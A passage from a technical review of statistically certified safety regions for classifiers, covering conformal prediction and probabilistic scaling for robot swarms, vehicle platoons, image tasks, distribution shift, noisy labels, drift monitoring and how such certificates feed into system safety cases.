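where v is the robot's preferred speed of 0.12 metres per second, Δt the 0.1 seconds between control steps, and τ_rot the extra 0.5 seconds for turning. The result is between 14.4 and 38.4 centimetres, depending on τ. They describe it as very conservative, since the worst case it allows for practically never happens. All the sampled margins were smaller than this. The trial therefore shows what statistical calibration can offer when the provably safe setting would take up too much space, at the price of a collision in some runs.

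### Predicting collisions from how robots spread out

Toscano-Duran and colleagues replaced the three settings with measurements of how the robots were distributed during a run. They used persistent entropy, which comes from topology, the mathematics of shape and connectedness. Imagine a growing disc around each robot. Separate groups of discs gradually merge, and the method records how long each group lasts before it joins another. If a group's lifetime makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

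H = -Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For example, lifetimes of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 give an entropy of 1.25, while five equal lifetimes give ln 5, or 1.61. Entropy is high when the robots are evenly spread and low when they form tight clusters with empty space between them. For 20 robots, the maximum is about 3. The classifier received the mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range of the entropy over the whole run.

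The table compares these inputs with the three settings, using ε = 0.1 throughout:

| Inputs and classifier | Calibration | Miss rate | Safe runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, polynomial kernel (2024) | Probabilistic scaling | 7% | 84% |
| | Conformal prediction | 10% | 85% |
| Settings, Gaussian kernel (2025) | Probabilistic scaling | 9.9% | 67.9% |
| | Conformal prediction | 10.1% | 69% |
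| Entropy, Gaussian kernel (2025) | Probabilistic scaling | 11.9% | 74.3% |
| | Conformal prediction | 16.9% | 84.1% |

With the same Gaussian kernel, the topological inputs kept more safe runs than the settings did, but they also missed more collisions under both calibrations. Toscano-Duran and colleagues nevertheless write that the topological inputs performed better "across all metrics". The polynomial classifier from the earlier study kept more safe runs and missed fewer collisions than either. That comparison is approximate because the new runs lasted 200 seconds instead of five minutes, but it suggests that the choice of kernel mattered at least as much as the new inputs.

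The readable rules improved more clearly. Rules that accepted runs with a mean or median entropy above 2.68 kept 69% of the safe runs and missed 9% of the unsafe ones, compared with 70% and 21% for the two rules on settings. But the rules are very sensitive to the threshold. Those extracted after conformal calibration, with thresholds of 2.66 for the mean and 2.65 for the median, kept 100% of the safe runs but missed 26% of the unsafe ones.

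The study also considered deadlocks, in which robots block each other and stop moving. Since deadlocks hardly ever occurred with margins up to 10 centimetres, Toscano-Duran and colleagues extended the range to 50 centimetres. Here "unsafe" means a run with a deadlock. The results were as follows:

| Region for deadlocks | ρ | Miss rate | Deadlock-free runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0 | 5.3% | 74.7% |
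| Probabilistic scaling | -0.12 | 7.3% | 80.1% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.17 | 2.7% | 66% |

This is a rare published example of a negative ρ. The trained classifier was stricter than the guarantee required, so probabilistic scaling moved the boundary outward and removed some of the false alarms.

Deadlocks tend to occur when entropy is high and collisions when it is low, so a run free of both should have intermediate entropy. The combined rule gives a range of 2.68 to 2.75 for the mean and the median. The paper doesn't report how many runs fall in this range or how many of those still have a collision or a deadlock.

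A larger limitation is that the inputs are available only after a run ends, so the classifier can't label a run unsafe until the collision has already happened. Toscano-Duran and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the search for settings that lead to a safe entropy to future work. The three settings in the earlier study are known before the robots start, so the safety region based on them can guide a decision, while the entropy region can only help to analyse what went wrong.

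### Six pairs of images

In their 2024 image study, Carlevaro and colleagues applied probabilistic scaling to a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for pictures. The network had three convolutional layers, and they trained it for only three to five passes through the data. The six tasks were to distinguish handwritten digits (1 from 7, 3 from 8 and 2 from 5), cars from trucks, normal chest X-rays from those showing pneumonia, and Renaissance from Baroque paintings.

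Before calibration, the network missed at most 5% of the protected class in every task except cars and trucks, where it labelled 38% of the cars as trucks. The method can lower that rate by accepting fewer pictures as trucks, but this network confuses the two classes so often that a strict ε would leave few trucks in the region.

Only the X-ray task involves a real safety question. Carlevaro and colleagues report a miss rate of at most 1% at ε = 0.01, but they don't report the share of healthy patients that the region keeps at that setting, so readers can't tell how many would be sent for unnecessary tests.

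The data set may also be too small to support the certificate. With ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the δ used in the group's other trials, the paper's sample-size rule requires 10,320 calibration images. The whole collection contains 5,856, and some of those were needed for training and testing. Even if all of them had been available for calibration, the smallest δ the rule would have allowed is about one in 2,500.

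A valid certificate at this level was still possible. Setting r = 1 requires 1,375 calibration images and would leave about 4,480 for the other two sets, but the region would probably exclude many healthy patients. A more moderate choice would be 1,500 calibration images and r = 8, for which the failure probability is just under 2%. The paper gives neither δ nor the calibration size for this task, so the 1% is best read as an observed result, not a certified one.

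Carlevaro and colleagues also ran conformal prediction on all six tasks, with ε between 0.01 and 0.5. In five of them, the share of prediction sets that omitted the true label followed ε closely. For the X-rays, it was far lower than ε. Conformal prediction should come close to ε when calibration and test images come from the same source and few scores are tied, so a large gap in either direction is a reason to check whether the images come from the same source.

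The plots of set sizes also indicate the network's error rate, because empty sets replace sets with both labels once ε exceeds that rate. Carlevaro and colleagues report that this happened at about 0.25 for the X-rays and 0.4 for the vehicles and the paintings. The network must have misclassified roughly a quarter of the X-rays and 40% of the vehicles and paintings. Guessing between two equally common classes would misclassify half.

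For the X-rays and paintings, miss rates were low before calibration largely because the networks labelled too many images as the protected class. A network that labels most healthy lungs as diseased will miss few cases of pneumonia. On the digit tasks, by contrast, the network was so accurate that sets with both labels never occurred, and calibration had little left to correct.

### Warnings for drivers and robots

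All these trials required hundreds or thousands of labelled cases. Because data on dangerous situations is hard to collect outside a simulator, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* how few dangerous examples a warning system needs. They found that it needs about 1/ε for a miss rate of ε, or about 20 for a miss rate of 5%.

Their system reduces a prediction of the near future to a score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, and warns if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer collects situations that became dangerous and looks at the scores the system gave them beforehand. With 30 such situations and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores. The system then warns whenever the predicted distance is at or below the largest one that preceded danger in the data.

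The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With 30 examples, the average miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%, but the miss rate exceeds 5% for up to 21% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for up to 4%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that 30 correct warnings can't prove a miss rate below 5% with high confidence.

They argue that their guarantee is enough for a single driver, who will rarely be in more than one such situation, but less reassuring for a company with many vehicles, because failures may happen together. On two sets of real driving data, they found that failures were not strongly correlated. That evidence covers successive situations on the road, so it doesn't rule out the risk that all the vehicles share one unlucky threshold.

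Luo and colleagues tested the method on driver warnings and on a robot that grasps objects. The miss rates stayed within the guarantee, and for many configurations less than 1% of safe situations triggered a false alarm. These results are far better than those for platoons, probably because of the score. A forecast of where the nearby cars will be separates danger from safety much better than the speed and spacing at the start of braking. When Luo and colleagues used a worse score, the false alarm rate rose but the miss rate did not.

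Even a 1% false alarm rate can be high when danger is rare. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, a system with that rate gives about ten false warnings for every correct one.

### Learning from a person who says stop

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cases where nobody can write down what counts as unsafe. A person watches a robot, or a simulation of it, and stops each run as soon as it looks unsafe. The method saves the robot's state at that moment, such as its position and velocity, and uses the saved states to mark out a danger region.

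A new state belongs to this region if it is close enough to at least one saved state. Conformal prediction sets the distance threshold so that the region contains the next unsafe state with probability at least 1 - ε. As in the driver-warning system, this bounds the miss rate on average over the collected data.

Feldman and colleagues' main technical contribution is to use every saved state twice, as an example of danger and for calibration. Ordinary split conformal prediction would need a separate calibration set, which is wasteful when there are only about 25 examples. They instead compare each saved state with all the others, as though it were a new input. This usually requires a fresh calculation for every new input, but they prove that a single threshold computed in advance is enough for nearest-neighbour distances. With 25 examples, the smallest ε that can give a useful threshold is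 1/26, or 3.8%.

Any measure of distance between states keeps the guarantee valid, but a poor one makes the region larger and causes more false alarms. One trial, on a quadcopter that steers by camera, measured distance in a compressed representation of the images learned by a network. The resulting system could warn that the quadcopter was about to miss a gate it was supposed to fly through.

In a second application, when a quadcopter's planned path entered the danger region, a backup mode steered it towards states that had been safe in earlier flights. They tested this in 30 flights on real hardware, across six navigation tasks, and report that the backup mode made the original controller safer.

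The guarantee doesn't carry over to the improved controller. It concerns the states in which the original controller fails, and the backup mode takes the quadcopter along other paths, where it may fail in other ways. The guarantee also covers only the dangers that the observer recognised, because the system has no example to learn from if the observer misses a risk and lets the run continue.

The flights are evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but 30 are too few to measure a low failure rate. Even if all 30 had succeeded, and had been independent flights under the same conditions, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5% at 95% confidence.

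## Testing the assumptions before and during operation

The failure probability δ only covers bad luck in drawing the calibration set. If the cases in that set are dependent, mislabelled or unlike those in the field, the true error rate can exceed ε however small δ is, so engineers have to test these assumptions separately.

### Calibration data unlike the field

A boundary set in clear weather keeps out most clear-weather hazards. In rain, hazards may be more common or the classifier may score them as safer, and either change would put more of them inside the region.

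In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) measured such a shift with software that finds cars in laser scans of the road. The software runs four separately trained networks on each scan and rejects a detection when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They used Learn then Test to set this threshold on clear-weather frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, so that, with 95% confidence, an average of at most 10% of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong. With that threshold, the average was 9% on other clear-weather frames and 17% in rain.

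In rain, 42% of all detections were wrong, compared with 33% in clear weather, and the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames. The uncertainty scores did not reveal these changes. They separated correct from wrong detections about as well in both conditions, and their typical values moved by at most 0.03. Finding the changes required labelled rain data. The rain frames come from just 24 scenes, which also differ from the clear-weather scenes in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

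Larger changes in the data make coverage less reliable. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with conformal prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. A random forest's sets contained it for 96.7% of patients from the original data set but about 21% of patients from a second one, where none of the five models reached 25%. A change of manoeuvre can also affect forecast errors. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), 90% of a trajectory forecast's errors were within 20.2 metres in straight driving and within 29.7 metres in turns.

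A simulator can differ from the road in two ways. It may produce some inputs, such as high speeds, more often than they occur on the road. Engineers can detect this without outcome labels by training a second classifier to tell simulated inputs from recorded ones. If the classifier can do this on new data, the two sets of inputs have different distributions. A simulator may also compute the wrong outcome for a given input, for example because its simulated brakes are better than those on the real vehicles. Engineers need labelled cases from the road to detect that error.

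### Recalibrating without retraining

Carlevaro and colleagues emphasise that only the calibration data must match operating conditions. An engineer who moves a classifier to new conditions can therefore keep the trained model, collect labelled cases there and compute a new ρ.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set thresholds for a camera-based object detector to keep the average share of objects missed per image within 20%. With a threshold set on clear-day images, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. New thresholds set on night images brought the rate back within the limit without changing the detector, but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even at the lowest threshold, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects, so meeting a limit below that level requires a better detector.

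Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to recognise its conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't isolate fog. Using the strictest threshold everywhere avoids this. If the joint error rate is at most ε in every condition, it is at most ε in any mixture of them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on mixtures of 26 domains. Ordinary calibration missed its target in some mixtures, while the strictest threshold met it in all of them but was far more conservative than necessary.

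### Weighting the calibration cases

Sometimes only the frequency of the inputs changes, while the chance of a hazard at each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = density of x in the field / density of x in the calibration source.

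For a new input x, calibration case i then receives the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + ... + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The conformal threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration cases with scores at or below it add up to at least 1 - ε. The remaining share belongs to the new case and counts as lying above every calibration score. With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

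Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aerofoil noise, using intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial one. Weighting with the correct densities raised this to 90.8%, but the results varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted cases determined much of the threshold. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

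n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration events happened in rain, but half of all events in the field will happen in rain. Each rainy event gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each dry one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives this estimate a theoretical basis. The sampling error falls at the usual 1/√n rate if and only if the average of w² over the calibration source is finite. In the example, that average is 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is again about 360.

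A guarantee with a stated δ can require more samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration source and 1% of the field, so each member has a weight of about 21. A bound based on the largest weight would divide the sample size by 21. Pournaderi's bound divides it by about 5 when the permitted error is 5%, because the group makes up so little of the field.

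To keep the safety-region theorem unchanged, an engineer can instead discard cases by rejection sampling, which keeps each case with probability w(x) divided by the largest weight. In the rain example, it keeps all 100 rainy events and about 100 of the 900 dry ones. The remaining cases have the same distribution as cases in the field, so the ordinary binomial condition applies to them. However, rejection sampling loses data, and because it is random, two analysts with the same calibration set will get different boundaries.

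All these corrections fail if the chance of a hazard changes for a given input. For example, if a classifier receives speed and spacing but no measure of grip, the same inputs will lead to a collision more often on a wet road, because braking distances are longer. Weighting also can't represent conditions absent from the calibration data. Engineers may cap very large weights to stabilise the result, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that this generally biases the estimated risk. Estimating the weights from data adds further error, which the guarantee must allow for.

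### When hazards become more common

If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the joint error rate rises in proportion to the share of unsafe cases. An engineer who expects that share to rise from 5% to 20% can therefore keep a 1% bound by calibrating on the old data with ε = 0.25%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this kind of change as label shift and weights cases by label instead of by input. Unsafe cases would get a weight of 20/5 = 4 and safe cases 80/95 ≈ 0.84.

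The share of cases that trigger a warning gives a sign of such a change without any new labels. If m is the miss rate, f the false alarm rate and a the share of cases labelled unsafe, the share of truly unsafe cases is

(a - f) / (1 - m - f).

In the earlier example with 10,000 braking events, m is 20% and f is 38%. When the share of collisions rises from 5% to 20%, the share of warnings rises only from 40% to 46%. An operator could easily overlook this increase, even though the number of missed hazards has quadrupled. The formula also gives a wrong answer if the safe cases have started to look different.

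In medical triage, the equivalent of a missed hazard is a patient with a serious condition who is released without being examined. A prediction set that omits the true label is harmful only if it leads to such a release, so *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) looks at these releases.

### Frames from one drive

Counting frames from one drive as independent cases overstates the evidence. Suppose an engineer collects 2,080 frames from 52 drives, 40 from each, and sets r = 52 for ε = 0.05. The binomial condition gives a failure probability below one in a million. In the extreme case where all frames from a drive have the same label and boundary value, the 52nd highest value belongs to the second-worst drive. The data are equivalent to 52 independent cases with r = 2, and the failure probability is B(1; 52, 0.05), or 26%.

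Patel and Jung tested 240 combinations of threshold, condition and limit to see whether the data proved that the limit held or that it didn't. They reached a verdict in 168 combinations when they treated frames as independent, but in only 5 when they treated each whole recording as one independent unit, and in all 5 the limit held. By this stricter standard, the increase from 9% to 17% in rain is an estimate, not a proven violation.

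A random split of the frames hides dependence between them, because frames from the same drive end up in both the calibration set and the test set. If the test error is clearly higher or varies much more when the data are split by drive instead, the frames are dependent.

The simplest remedy is to draw one random frame from each drive. The engineer can also compute one score per drive. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on whole driving sessions from three cities, and the observed coverage over 150 further sessions was consistent with the guarantee. Even separate recordings may not be fully independent. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes scenes come from one continuous log and share a vehicle, day and weather.

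### Wrong labels

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, correct the overly strict Neyman-Pearson thresholds that result when records list harmless events as collisions. Let m₀ be the share of cases recorded as unsafe that really are unsafe, and m₁ the share of cases recorded as safe that are really unsafe. Let q₀(ρ) and q₁(ρ) be the shares of these two recorded groups that the classifier labels unsafe. The miss rate measured against the recorded labels then exceeds the true one by

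D(ρ) = [(1 - m₀) / (m₀ - m₁)] × [q₀(ρ) - q₁(ρ)].

To derive the formula, let g be the share of truly unsafe cases that the classifier labels unsafe, minus the share of truly safe cases that it labels unsafe. A share 1 - m₀ of the recorded unsafe cases is actually safe, which raises the recorded miss rate by (1 - m₀)g. Mixing the classes also shrinks the observed difference q₀ - q₁ from g to (m₀ - m₁)g. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the fraction in the formula.

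Yao and colleagues use the same two bell curves as the earlier Neyman-Pearson example, with 15% of the labels in each recorded group wrong. Setting the recorded miss rate to 5% puts the boundary at 2.52. At that boundary, q₀ is 95% and q₁ is 74%, so D is about 4.4 percentage points and the true miss rate is only 0.6%. The classifier raises false alarms on 70% of safe cases, compared with 36% at a true miss rate of 5%.

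The adjusted algorithm sets aside part of the data to estimate D. For each candidate threshold, it computes the miss-rate limit that the umbrella algorithm would certify, subtracts the estimate of D and picks the least strict threshold for which the result is at most α. This requires values for m₀ and m₁, which experts must supply. The table shows what happened in a simulation with 5% wrong labels in each group, α = δ = 0.1 and 2,000 recorded cases per class:

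| Assumed share of wrong labels | Runs with a miss rate above 10% | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 0% (no adjustment) | 0% | 26.8% |

Overstating the noise breaks the guarantee, and more data makes this worse. Even with only 200 cases per class, the limit failed in 13.6% of runs. An estimate of the noise that is correct on average can still be too high, so the experts should give a figure that is almost certainly too low.

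The method also assumes that labelling mistakes within each class are unrelated to the inputs. Annotators probably make more mistakes on borderline cases, which would violate this assumption.

Recording collisions as harmless weakens the bound of a safety region. If the records list a fraction a of the missed hazards as harmless, a joint bound of ε guarantees only ε/(1 - a). Mislabeling a tenth of them weakens a 1% bound to about 1.1%, and mislabeling half weakens it to 2%. A second annotator can estimate a by checking a random sample of the cases inside the region that were recorded as harmless.

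### Calibration data used for tuning

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* measured how often the in-region error rate exceeds its limit when an engineer adjusts the threshold until the error rate on the calibration data is acceptable. With 200 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the test error exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials. When the threshold was based on the Clopper-Pearson bound, the test error never exceeded the limit in those trials.

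A calibration set can also gradually become training data if a team checks every software release against it and revises the model after each disappointing result. Dividing δ by the number of releases doesn't fix this, because that correction requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. A typical sign is an error rate that stays just under the limit on the calibration set but is higher on fresh cases. The team then needs a new calibration set, which it should keep away from the people who tune the model.

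### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The certificate limits how often a randomly drawn case is a hazard that the classifier misses. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can keep reusing a single harmful input found inside the region. The miss rate for these attacks is then 100%, however low the certified average. Many nearly identical inputs just inside the boundary may be a sign that someone is searching for such an input, although a careful attacker can vary them.

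*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* shows how much an attacker might gain just by choosing the right image generator. A detector of AI-generated pictures was limited to 20% fakes among the images it accepted as real. The actual share ranged from 0-2% for BigGAN and GLIDE to 23-30% for Midjourney and VQDM, so an attacker would naturally choose one of the latter two.

A defender can calibrate separately for each known type of attack and use the strictest threshold. In the same study, this removed the observed violations but, at a looser limit of 40%, reduced the share of images the detector could accept from 70% to 3%. It also offers no guarantee against new types of attack. The certificate describes only ordinary traffic, so the system needs other defences against an attacker who adapts.

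### An acceptance test on fresh cases

Before deployment, an engineer can test several assumptions at once by counting missed hazards in new, independently labelled field data. Suppose a region with ε = 0.01 was calibrated on 10,320 events with r = 52, and the engineer then collects 2,000 braking events, each from a separate drive. Only the events inside the region need outcome labels, because no other event can be a missed hazard.

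If the field matches the calibration data, the joint error rate should be about 0.5%, so the engineer expects about 10 missed hazards. A rate exactly at the 1% limit would produce 20 on average. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, the binomial distribution gives two cut-offs. With 11 or fewer missed hazards, the data show that the region meets the bound, and with 30 or more, that it breaks it. Anything in between leaves the question open. The table shows how likely each result is:

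| True joint error rate | Expected missed hazards | 11 or fewer: passes | 12 to 29: undecided | 30 or more: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 70% | 30% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 30 | below 0.1% | 48% | 52% |
| 2% | 40 | below 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

The test fails to raise an alarm 4% of the time if the true rate is twice the limit, but almost half the time if it is one and a half times the limit, so the absence of an alarm does not count as a pass. Patel and Jung use the same three outcomes and recommend recording more independent drives when the result is undecided. For a 1% limit and this chance of error, a pass requires at least 368 independent cases, even if none is a missed hazard.

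Comparing the number of missed hazards with the expected 10 can also reveal a shift before the bound fails. If field data matched the calibration data, 19 or more missed hazards would occur only about 1% of the time. A count of 19 is therefore a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't prove that the region breaks the bound.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change after the test, but repeating a fixed test every week would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Sequential monitors avoid this with an imaginary bet. For the 1% limit, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2 after each missed hazard and by 0.98/0.99 after every other event. As long as the true rate is at most 1%, the stake doesn't grow on average, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

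If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 800 events. If the rate stays at 0.5% for the first 1,000 events and then rises to 2%, the stake shrinks to about 0.001 before the rise, and the alarm comes about 2,500 events after it. Dividing the initial stake among bets that begin at different times reduces this delay.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average risk since deployment has become too high. This average can react slowly to a change. For example, if the error rate is 0.5% for the first 10,000 events and then jumps to 2%, the overall average takes another 5,000 events to reach 1%.

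Other monitors check only the inputs, so they need no outcome labels. Conformal test martingales rank each new score against all earlier ones and test whether the ranks stay evenly spread. According to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that scores from after a shift join the comparison group, so later scores soon look normal. Comparing every score with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the monitor must then allow for sampling error in that set.

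An input monitor can raise an alarm when the error rate hasn't risen, and it can also miss a rise, as the rain data of Patel and Jung illustrate.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Error monitors depend on true labels, which often take time to obtain. If a fleet brakes 10,000 times a day and labelling takes two weeks, a rise in the joint error rate from 1% to 2% adds 1,400 missed hazards before the first label from after the rise arrives.

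When a robot waits because the classifier labels a crossing unsafe, it leaves no record of whether it could have crossed safely. The operator can't measure the false alarm rate or the miss rate from such records because they don't show how many of the avoided crossings were truly unsafe.

The joint error rate is easier to monitor because all missed hazards lie inside the region, where the system acts and outcomes occur. Those outcomes are also enough to tighten the boundary. Suppose a new field sample of n events contains at least r unsafe events inside the current region. These have higher boundary values than any unsafe event outside it, so the r-th highest value among unsafe events is the same as it would be with complete labels. If there are fewer than r, complete labels could only have loosened the boundary, so the engineer can safely leave it unchanged.

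This works only if the system records what would have happened without intervention. If a driver brakes early and prevents a collision that the classifier missed, the log records a harmless event. A cautious remedy is to count every such intervention as an unsafe case. The problem is worse for an object detector, because a missed object "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it. Someone must label a random sample of the recorded images to find these misses.

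To loosen the boundary, an engineer also needs outcomes from outside the region. A chip factory can test a random 5% of its rejected chips and count each result 20 times. A vehicle developer can't send cars into likely collisions, so it has to get those outcomes from a closed track or a simulator, which may differ from the road.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead recalibrate on unlabelled field data, using labels from the classifier itself. On three standard image collections, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. However, the method can hide missed hazards, the errors that matter most, because a collision that the classifier labels safe enters the new calibration set as a safe case.

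## What the certificate adds to the case that a whole system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A certified region provides one number for that argument, a limit on missed hazards per decision. Passengers and regulators care about accidents per hour, and converting the limit into an hourly accident rate requires facts about the rest of the system.

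### From decisions to accidents per hour

If every missed hazard leads to an accident unless some backup prevents it, then

accidents per hour = decisions per hour × joint error rate × chance that the backup fails.

Suppose that each time the leader of a platoon brakes, a classifier labels the event safe or unsafe. The followers brake normally if the label is "safe" and at full force if it is "unsafe". A separate radar-based emergency brake is the backup for missed hazards. With six braking events an hour and a joint error rate at the limit of ε = 0.01, the classifier misses 0.06 hazards an hour. If the backup fails in 1% of those cases, the platoon has 0.0006 collisions an hour, or about one every 1,700 hours. A fleet of 1,000 platoons that each drive 2,000 hours a year would have about 1,200 collisions a year.

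For an illustrative target of one collision in 10 million hours, the same backup would require an ε of about 1.7 in a million.

The backup's 1% failure rate must apply to the hazards that the classifier misses. Heavy rain, for example, might blind the radar and also make the classifier's scores less reliable. A backup that fails in only 1% of hazards overall could still fail in 20% of those the classifier misses, and the platoon would then have a collision every 83 hours. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly advises applicants who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two versions have uncorrelated errors.

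Testing the backup also limits the confidence in the result. Showing with 95% confidence that the backup fails at most 1% of the time requires testing it on 299 hazards that the classifier missed, and it must catch all of them. The bound on the accident rate then holds with about 95% confidence, however small the classifier's δ is.

The same joint error rate can pose different risks depending on whether the errors cluster. A classifier that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so ε = 0.01 allows 360 misses an hour. If each dangerous situation lasts three seconds and the classifier misses it throughout, those 360 misses come from 12 situations, each of which may end in a collision. If the misses are isolated, the next decision, a tenth of a second later, will usually catch the hazard. Treating a whole braking event as one case avoids this ambiguity, provided that a warning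 too late to prevent the collision counts as a miss.

### How small a rate sampling can certify

The braking example needs an ε near one in a million. At δ = one in a million, even the strictest calibration (r = 1), which leaves no known unsafe case inside the region, needs about 13.8 million independent cases. Allowing one unsafe case inside raises the number to 16.7 million, and the usual 7.47 rule requires about 103 million. At 95% confidence, the strictest calibration still needs 3 million.

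The table applies the strictest calibration to the braking gate, with a backup that fails in 1% of missed hazards. The last column assumes that 100 platoons each drive 2,000 hours a year to collect the data.

| ε | Collisions per million hours, at most | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 1,375 | Less than a day |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 138,200 | 6 weeks |
| 0.000001 | 0.06 | 13.8 million | 11.5 years |

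A simulator could produce 13.8 million events much faster, but tiny differences between simulated and real driving would matter. If one real event in 100,000 is a type of hazard that the simulator never produces, and the classifier misses every one, the joint error rate is at least ten times the certified limit. Recording one event in 100,000 wrongly could make the certified limit similarly unreliable.

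Engineers can reduce the data they need by combining two independent safeguards. If each fails at most once in 1,000 events, both fail together at most once in a million, and certifying each takes only about 13,800 cases. This saving depends on independence. Without it, engineers would have to test the joint failure rate directly, which again takes 13.8 million cases.

Prior evidence about a classifier can also reduce the number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to do this. An assessor states only the beliefs that the development evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the classifier meets its design target. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The method's result is the lowest confidence in the classifier that any of them gives after being updated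 with the operating data.

Their model covers a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. It has two unknown error rates, the shares of all decisions that are false alarms and missed hazards, so the second is the joint error rate. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence a that the two rates add up to at most p. After n decisions without an error, the confidence that they add up to at most b is at least

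a(1 - p)ⁿ / [a(1 - p)ⁿ + (1 - a)(1 - b)ⁿ].

In the example, the prior confidence a is 90% and p is about one in 10 billion. For b = one in a million, the formula gives 95% confidence after about 750,000 error-free decisions, a quarter of the 3 million that sampling alone requires. If a were 50%, it would take 2.9 million. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from the assessor's belief in the design, which the operating data can't confirm at that level.

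Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that, after an error, an assessor can need far more evidence to regain confidence if the records show the type of error. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the records don't show whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the records do show the type, it takes about 10 trillion.

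More detailed records lower confidence here because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good classifier that almost never makes one type of error. In the example, the rate for each type can be as low as one in 10¹⁵. An observed error of that type is then strong evidence that the classifier isn't good. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two rates combined, a good classifier might never make one type of error. A single error then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further driving cannot restore it. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the errors and using the lowest result.

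If the assessor has some doubt that decisions are independent, more error-free data can lower the guaranteed confidence. In one calculation, the confidence first rises with the number of error-free decisions and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without errors may just mean that the vehicle has stayed in easy conditions, where even a poor classifier makes no mistakes.

These results don't transfer directly to a calibrated safety region, because the calculation counts false alarms and missed hazards together, and calibration allows many false alarms in order to avoid misses. A classifier that raises a false alarm in a third of harmless events would fail such an assessment almost immediately. Salako and Muhammad say that the method can be extended to measure the two errors separately. They don't convert their rates into risk per hour, and they describe their reliability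 targets as illustrative.

### Using the region as an operating limit

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which engineers have validated it, such as dry motorways in daylight. A certified region can set a limit within this domain. A vehicle acts normally while the input is inside the region and takes a fallback action, such as slowing down or widening the gap to the vehicle ahead, when the input is outside it.

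Salako and Muhammad describe an architecture that suits this use. One channel plans the vehicle's motion, a second checks the plan, and a selector either approves the plan or switches to a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The certified classifier would be part of the checking channel.

The vehicle must also check that it is still in the conditions the certificate covers, because the classifier's inputs may not reveal a change such as ice on the road. EASA asks for monitoring that detects inputs outside the design domain and for functions that keep operation safe when such inputs occur. It notes that this monitoring can be fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much harder for camera images.

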